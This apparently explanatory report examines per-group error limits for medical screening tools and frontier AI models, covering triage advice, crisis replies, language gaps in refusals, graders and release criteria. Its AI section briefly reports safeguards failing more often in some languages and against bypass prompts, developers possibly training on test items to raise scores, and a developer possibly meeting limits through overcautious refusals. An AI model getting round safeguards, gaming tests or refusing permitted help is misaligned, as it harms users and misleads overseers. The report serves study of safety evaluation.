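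The improvement often did not carry over to new hospitals. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the researchers compared models' gaps at the original hospital with their gaps elsewhere. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. One model had almost no gap between men and women in the CheXpert data, but on MIMIC-CXR its failure rate rose by 3.9 points in women and 0.8 points in men.

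A developer who cannot test a model at the new hospital may do better to choose the version whose features reveal least about patients' age, sex and race. In 42 comparisons, such models had smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals, on average, than models chosen for the smallest gap at the original hospital. This may not hold at every hospital, so a regulator that sets a limit for each group would still need results from more than one site.

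### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the usual approach to fairness predictably leads to levelling down. Developers look for the most accurate model with equal error rates, and nothing in that goal prevents them from equalising those rates by making the better-served group worse off.

The cut-off example shows why they might. Suppose disease is harder to see in the minority and the developer must equalise the failure rates. The developer can lower the minority's cut-off to 1.0, which reduces its failure rate to the majority's 6.7%, or raise the majority's cut-off to 2.0, which increases its failure rate to the minority's 15.9%.

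| Way to equalise the failure rates | Change in misses | Change in false alarms | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the minority's cut-off | 18 fewer | 900 more | about 880 more |
| Raise the majority's cut-off | 350 more | 8,200 fewer | about 7,850 fewer |

Accuracy gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, and most people who take the test are healthy. A developer who maximised accuracy would therefore raise the majority's cut-off, and the program would miss 350 more ill people without detecting any more in the minority.

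Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two widely used fairness toolkits on standard income and credit datasets, not medical ones, and the software equalised results by helping one group and harming the other. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate in every group. Reports on fairness often give only the difference between groups, which hides such losses.

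They accept that levelling down can be fair when groups compete for something scarce or when it removes an unjust advantage. A developer might also temporarily worsen a model for the majority to give customers a reason to demand a better one for everybody. In cancer screening, however, detecting one patient's tumour does not make the program less accurate for another patient. A regulator can put pressure on a developer by withholding approval instead of letting the program miss more tumours, although patients may then have to wait for a useful system.

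Their alternative is a "minimum rate constraint", which requires a minimum level of performance in every group. Applied to detection rates, this is a per-group limit on the share of ill people missed. Under a limit of 10%, the program in the example fails because it misses 15.9% of ill people in the minority. Lowering the minority's cut-off would help it pass, but raising the majority's would not. Under a gap limit of 5 points, either change would be enough.

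A per-group limit removes this reason to level down, but developers could still do it. With a limit of 16%, the program would pass as it is and would still pass if the developer raised the majority's cut-off to reduce false alarms. A regulator could prevent this by adding the baseline rule.

The choice of measure also matters, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups but miss illness more often in one of them. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes training a model to reduce the largest difference in accuracy between groups, on the grounds that doctors and patients easily understand equal accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a model with equal accuracy is used on two groups of 100 people, each with 10 who are ill. If its only errors are five missed cases in the first group and five false alarms in the second, it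 is 95% accurate for both, but it misses half of the ill people in the first group and none in the second.

### Bowel screening and the supply of colonoscopies

Bowel cancer screening often starts with a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample. People whose result is above a cut-off have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Most programmes use the same cut-off for both sexes. FIT is a laboratory test, not an imaging program, but choosing its cut-off raises the same problem.

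The test misses a larger share of cancers in women than in men. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2018) summarises a study in which screening with a single cut-off detected 77.0% of cancers in men and 70.6% in women. *Fit Thresholds based on sex* (Clark, 2024) cites a comparison of nine such tests, all of which were less sensitive in women for cancers and advanced growths that can become cancerous.

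A lower cut-off for women would detect more of these cancers but would also send more healthy women for a colonoscopy, which occasionally injures the bowel. Men lose nothing if the health service can provide the extra colonoscopies; otherwise, someone else has to wait or go without.

Suppose a programme tests 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and 150 of the women have cancer. Raising the detection rate for women from 70.6% to 77% would find about 10 more cancers. If this takes 600 more colonoscopies and capacity is fixed, the programme has to raise the men's cut-off until 600 fewer men qualify. If one in 50 of those men has cancer, the programme misses 12 more cancers in men and finds two fewer in total. If one in 100 has cancer, it misses six more in men and finds four more in total.

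With a fixed number of colonoscopies, a programme finds the most cancers when the lowest-risk person referred from each group has the same chance of having a cancer found. A single referral cut-off for everyone may not achieve this. Physician's Weekly reports that in Danish screening data from 531,828 people, lower cut-offs for older people and higher ones for younger people increased both the share of cancers detected and the share of healthy people correctly cleared. However, younger people with cancer would be more likely to be missed.

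A screening programme that wants to treat women and men equally must still decide what to equalise. Fraser, a researcher at the University of Dundee, lists six options, including the share of people who test positive, the detection rate, and the share of cancers that appear between screening rounds. He suggests that programmes might start with the share who test positive because it is easy to measure. But if fewer women than men have cancer, equal shares of positive results would mean more colonoscopies per cancer found in women than in men. Fraser describes the supply of colonoscopies as an obvious problem that people avoid discussing.

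Colonoscopy capacity has already determined some cut-offs. The Netherlands raised its cut-off from 15 to 47 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool because it could not provide enough colonoscopies. Cancer Research UK reports that England is lowering its cut-off from 120 to 80 and aims to finish by March 2028. The UK National Screening Committee considers 20 optimal but recommends moving towards it gradually, as capacity allows.

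While capacity is growing, England could give women more of the new colonoscopies without taking any away from men. The baseline rule would allow this because men would be no worse off than they are today. But men would have fewer colonoscopies than if the programme lowered the cut-off equally for everyone, and some might die of cancers that an equal reduction would have found.

### When the trade-off is unavoidable

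A developer faces a real conflict only when no available version of the system would help one group without harming another. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a model that meets this condition. Zong and colleagues showed that many models do not meet it when they picked another version from among those they had already trained. A regulator could ask the developer for each group's failure rate and false alarms in every version it considered. If one version is at least as good for every group and better for the worst-served one, the developer has no good reason to sell another.

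Beyond that point, the conflict depends on what the groups have to share. If they share a cut-off, reducing misses in one group can cause more false alarms in the other. If they share a fixed supply of follow-up tests, it can cause more misses in the other group. They also share the developer's limited budget, so money spent collecting images from one group can't fund improvements for another. Separate cut-offs, more colonoscopies or a larger budget can ease these conflicts, but each has drawbacks.

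Sometimes the conflict is between members of the worst-served group. When disease is harder to see in this group, a lower cut-off catches more of its ill members but also sends more of its healthy members for unnecessary tests. A per-group limit on misses alone would require lowering the cut-off however many false alarms this caused, so the regulator also needs to limit false alarms in each group. If no cut-off can meet both limits, the group needs better images or a different test.

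## Subgroup thresholds for frontier AI models

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can contribute to deaths by telling someone with a medical emergency to wait until tomorrow, or by failing to direct a suicidal person to help. In these cases the person harmed is the one using the model, as with a patient wearing an oximeter, so failure-rate limits by age, sex or language carry over fairly directly.

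A model may also help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. The victims could be anyone, and their age or skin tone doesn't affect whether the model refuses. Whether it refuses may depend on the language and type of the request, and on the setting, such as whether the model is chatting or working as an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

### Medical advice

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance. In 33 of its 64 responses about clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor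 within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients, so they would not settle whether the gap is within a 5-point limit. The gap was larger in one case, a patient whose laboratory results showed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The advice was not urgent enough in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. With so few responses, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

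Differences between illnesses were much clearer. The advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack, 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis and none of 128 about strokes and other textbook emergencies. Thresholds set only by patients' race and sex would miss these differences.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on a single set of symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and changed only the patient's age and gender. The models answered 30 times for each combination, 630 times in all. They sent young women to emergency care significantly less often than men of the same age, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never sent young women there. The models tended to diagnose young women with a form of raised pressure in the skull that is more common in women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour or other growth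 among the possible causes. As with the X-ray programs, a real difference in disease rates can lead to more misses in one group. The paper recommends judging urgency separately from the most likely diagnosis. Its trials give strong evidence about these symptoms but little about how often women get worse advice in general.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in emergency cases and compared how often five models recommended too little urgency. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 2.79 times as often for women as for men among Hispanic patients, and 1.92 times as often among Black patients. GPT-4.1-Nano treated men and women about equally overall, but its ratio among Asian patients was 0.77, meaning it recommended too little urgency more often for men. These ratios show how the models react to a changed name and gender, and *EQUITRIAGE* did not link them to harm in real patients.

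Nurses' performance can serve as a baseline for some tasks. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares nurses with two older models on 1,505 children and reports how often each chose the right level of urgency.

| Age | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 years | 40.3% | 76.9% | 48.0% |
| 2–5 years | 56.4% | 72.6% | 49.0% |
| 6–11 years | 56.5% | 77.1% | 47.2% |
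| 12–17 years | 52.5% | 77.9% | 44.3% |

On these figures, ChatGPT 4o would meet the baseline rule in every age group, while Grok 3 did worse than the nurses in all but the youngest. Yet a gap limit of 5 points would reject ChatGPT 4o, whose accuracy differs by 5.3 points between age groups, and accept Grok 3, whose accuracy differs by 4.7. Accuracy also counts rating a case as too urgent as an error, so a real threshold would have to use missed emergencies instead.

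Studies of real patients provide almost no evidence on how the safety of AI triage differs between demographic groups. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found four studies that met its criteria, in which the tools gave safe advice in 81% to 97.6% of cases. None compared safety between these groups, although two had collected enough data to do so. According to *AI Triage in Primary Care*, evaluations also rarely account for dialects or patients with limited English.

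### Replies to people in crisis

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and set weighted criteria for a good reply to each. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%. Models averaged 70.7% when the user was under 18 and 71.0% when the user was an adult. Only two models had a significant gap, scoring about 3 points higher for adults.

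This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Rein and colleagues acknowledge, the criteria for under-18s did not cover the particular resources a minor needs. The test therefore could not show whether the replies suited a child. The score also gives partial credit, so it is not a failure rate. Among conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, 35.3% of replies left out at least one recommended step, such as naming a suitable crisis service. Of the 200 incomplete replies the researchers examined, 5.5% offered no route to human help. Together, the two figures suggest that about 2% of people whose crisis the model fully recognised would get no such route.

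Some of the worst failures depended on the conversation, not on who the user was. One model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations overall, but in 34.2% of those with a pattern of escalation and only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in ChatGPT Health, which can show a banner linking to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of one suicidal patient's case, but in none after they added normal blood test results. Comparing men with women, or Black patients with white patients, would have revealed no difference.

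One outside evaluator already applies a limit specifically to minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* currently requires products for minors to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, which amounts to a failure limit of 5% for that group. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, does not average its ratings, because good results elsewhere could then offset a life-or-death failure. It gets some funding from makers of products it evaluates but says it alone decides its results.

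In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. With the new protections on, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted and fell below the 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

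Developers publish some results of this kind themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on pre-release tests, describes the model's child safety and mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Matching this baseline does not show that either model is good enough. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of its products around the time of the institute's assessment.

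### Refusals by language and type of request

Average failure rates are especially misleading when an attacker can choose the worst case. Suppose a model's safeguards fail for 0.1% of dangerous requests in English but 20% in a language that makes up one request in 1,000. The average failure rate is 0.12%, but an attacker who translates a request into that language gets past the safeguards 20% of the time. The usual objection that the group is too small does not apply, because attackers can use the language however few people normally do. Even a regulator who cares only about total deaths therefore has reason to limit the failure rate in the worst language.

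*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, by AI safety institutes and government bodies from Asia, Africa, Europe, North America and Australia. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages. Human reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful for doing harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable.

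Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by at most 10 to 15%. The gaps were larger for prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the replies to these prompts were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

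A later joint exercise tested models as agents. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the models passed about 40% of the tests in English, slightly more than in other languages overall, though they did worse in English in some categories. Agents were less safe than models had been in the earlier conversational tests, so the setting may have mattered more than the language here.

Newer models may have smaller gaps between languages. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless reply rate of 97.84% on harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. But all seven have many millions of speakers, and results may be worse in languages with less training data. The summary also shows how an average can hide failures on one type of request, as the model failed more than 25% of the time on questions about illegal and controlled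 substances.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 also differ by type of request. In long conversations, the model became safer on biological weapons but less safe on surveillance and influence operations. When it acted as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

A failure to refuse does not always help an attacker, because the answer may be meaningless or invented. Vij and colleagues found more such answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. This protection is only temporary, because each new model tends to be more fluent. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends measuring how much a model adds to what the user could already do, and reporting results by language instead of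 as a single score. It also suggests tiers of coverage, with full testing in some languages and a safety floor for those with the least data.

### One failure in 10,000 among a billion users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose that 0.1% of them belong to a group, that each member has one critical exchange a week, and that the model fails in one such exchange out of 10,000. Then

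1,200,000,000 × 0.001 × 1/10,000 = 120 failures a week,

or about 6,200 a year. Not every failure would lead to a death. For most groups one critical exchange a week is also too many, and with one a year there would be about two failures a week. The size of the group is realistic, though. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would now be 1.8 million people.

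An overall limit would do little to protect such a group. If every user had one critical exchange a week and the limit were one failure in 10,000 exchanges, the group's failure rate could reach 10%, or 120,000 failures a week, as long as nobody else experienced any.

Showing that the group's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent test conversations without a failure, by the 3/n rule. A model with half that failure rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. DistressBench has 718 conversations for all groups together, so it could at best show a failure rate below about one in 240.

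Real use produces evidence far faster. The group in the example would have 30,000 critical exchanges in about four hours, but nobody grades these conversations as they happen or knows for certain which users belong to the group.

### From test conversations to real users

An oximeter only measures blood oxygen, but a single frontier model may write software and answer questions about chest pain. Because a developer cannot list every kind of critical exchange in advance, there is no natural set of cases from which to calculate a failure rate. The model is also only one part of a product. Anthropic tests Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, the standing instructions the model normally receives, to see its underlying tendencies more clearly. A regulator concerned with users' safety would also need to test the finished product.

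Most users never tell a chatbot their race, and some lie about their age. OpenAI uses software to estimate age from signs such as activity times and conversation topics. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. Such errors count towards the failure rate for teenagers. Suppose the teen version fails in 1% of crises and the ordinary version in 5%, and the software recognises 80% of teenagers. Their failure rate is then

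0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%.

The product would exceed a limit of 1.5% for teenagers, although the teen version on its own would meet it.

Simulated users differ from real ones. Adding "Black woman" to a tidy case description tests how those words change a model's answer, but real patients may also differ in dialect, spelling and which symptoms they mention. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to get worse advice than their test suggests, because people under-report symptoms. An account's history can also affect the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In a separate article, the institute concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't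 a teen living their life alongside the product".

#### Graders that err

Few developers could pay people to read 30,000 conversations for every group, so another model usually does the grading. Rein and colleagues used a panel of three models. The panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.73 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.64). In the joint language test, however, the automated grader's verdicts differed from human reviewers' on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common type of disagreement, the grader accepted a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

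A grader that is less accurate in one language than in another can reverse a comparison of their failure rates. Suppose 15% of a model's replies are harmful in English and 20% in Japanese, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful replies in English but 60% in Japanese. The measured rates are then 13.5% in English and 12% in Japanese, so the model looks safer in Japanese. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to validate graders separately in each language.

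Rare failures require an even better grader. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies will flag about 300 of 30,000 conversations, which people can check by hand. Missed failures are harder to correct. If the grader misses half of them and finds none in 30,000 conversations, the test only shows that the failure rate is below about one in 5,000.

#### Models that change every few months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and version 5.1 in September, then announced version 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The safeguards around a model can also change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, so some users get answers from a different model than the one they chose. Developers can repeat an automated test within days of an update, but a study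 in which clinicians write cases and check graders takes much longer and may describe a version that few people still use.

### Error bars and forecasts

Evaluations of language models often report a score without its uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended reporting standard errors and treating related questions as clusters, because a model that fails one question in a cluster is likely to fail the others.

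The ChatGPT Health study found a 52% failure rate across 64 emergency responses. If the responses were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. But they cover only two illnesses, with failure rates of 88% and 16%, and treating each illness as a cluster raises the standard error to about 36 points. The study shows that ChatGPT Health can miss emergencies, but not how often it does so in general. Estimating that rate more precisely would require testing more illnesses rather than repeating the same prompts.

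Miller also recommended comparing models on the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. This also works for comparing groups, when a tester changes only the patient's gender in each question.

Other research tries to forecast rare failures from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated each prompt's probability of producing a certain harmful reply. When that reply was a specific text, they could calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the text would almost never appear in an ordinary test. They then examined how the probability for the riskiest prompt grew as they included more prompts, and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

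Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a one in 10,000 chance. With a hundred times as many prompts, the number of zeros in the odds has halved from eight to four. If another hundredfold increase halves it again, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one in 100 chance. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

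The method could reduce the need for enormous tests, but it assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. If nobody from a group contributed to the test, the trend may not apply to that group. The same is true if attackers invent a new kind of prompt.

### What developers and regulators accept now

Frontier developers mostly define acceptable risk by what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that the models had reached only CB-1 and released Fable with biological safeguards.

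Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to rate the risk from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, the same system card raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports such judgements with a chain of claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can examine the reasoning but cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in 1,000 or one in a million.

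OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also relies on capability levels. It covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This limit depends on total harm, so bad advice that kills people one at a time mostly falls outside it, even if the deaths are concentrated in one group.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to define their own tiers of risk and explain which they consider acceptable. They must base the tiers mainly on the model's capabilities and leave a safety margin. The code sets no maximum failure rate.

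Taylor reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the US FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, but its content is still unknown. Whether FDA rules for medical devices apply depends on a product's intended use, so even strict guidance might not cover a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment.

None of these thresholds limits how often a model may fail a particular group. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold does, but the institute can only publish a bad rating, not stop a release.

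### Five draft release criteria

The table shows how each of the five rules might be worded as a condition for releasing a model, using invented figures. "Misses" are cases in which the model fails to direct someone in a clear crisis to suitable help. The "listed groups" could be minors, adults and speakers of each language the developer supports.

| Rule | Criterion for crisis replies | Criterion for requests that could enable mass harm |
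|---|---|---|
| Overall limit | Misses stay below 1% across all users | Safeguards fail for fewer than 0.1% of dangerous requests overall |
| Gap limit | Miss rates differ by less than 2 points between listed groups | Failure rates differ by less than 1 point between languages |
| Per-group limit | Misses stay below 5% in every listed group, with 95% confidence | Safeguards fail for fewer than 1% of dangerous requests in every tested language, setting and type of request |
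| Baseline rule | No listed group has more misses than with the previous model, within a margin of 1 point | Safeguards are no weaker in any language or setting than in the previous model |
| Evidence requirement | The developer publishes miss rates and error bars for listed groups, validates graders and samples real conversations | The developer publishes failure rates by language and setting, and lets outsiders search for weaknesses |

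The baseline rule is easier to test for crisis replies than for cars or oximeters, because the old and new models can answer the same messages. Suppose each model misses 5% of crises, and only one model fails in 4% of conversations. It would then take about 3,100 conversations per group to show with 80% power that the new model is at most 1 point worse. If each model answered different conversations, it would take about 7,400 per model in each group.

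The baseline rule can be dangerously weak for mass harm. If a new model is much better at biology than the old one, the same failure rate could cause far more harm, because each failure gives an attacker better instructions. A gap limit also fits poorly, since safeguards that were equally weak in every language would satisfy it. The per-group limit matches how an attacker would search for weaknesses, but testers can check only the languages and settings they think of.

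### The case against a release criterion

At this scale, a limit that is practical to test may be far too loose. In the earlier example, a developer could show that the miss rate is below 5% with 59 flawless conversations, but a 5% miss rate would mean 60,000 misses a week. A limit of one in 10,000 would be more appropriate, but testing it takes 30,000 conversations and a nearly perfect grader. Critics could reasonably fear that passing the loose test would make parents and doctors less careful. Still, the loose test would catch some of the failures that testers are finding now, because a product that misses more than one in four warranted referrals would not pass it.

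A developer might also meet a limit in ways that hurt the group. It could stop answering medical questions in Kiswahili, or add a crisis number to every reply, even when the user only wants help with homework. ChatGPT Health recommended overly urgent care in 65% of cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home. A release criterion would therefore need to limit false alarms and refusals as well as misses. Developers could also train a model on conversations like those in the test, which would raise its score without necessarily making it safer for real users. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private, partly to detect this.

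As with medical devices, a fixed limit can also block a model that serves a group better than the one it would replace.

Some of these objections are weaker if the limit applies to products sold for a particular purpose instead of to the underlying model. ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT for Teens each have a stated use and intended users, which makes it easier to define the critical cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. But people also ask ordinary chatbots about chest pain, and a rule for health products would not cover those conversations.
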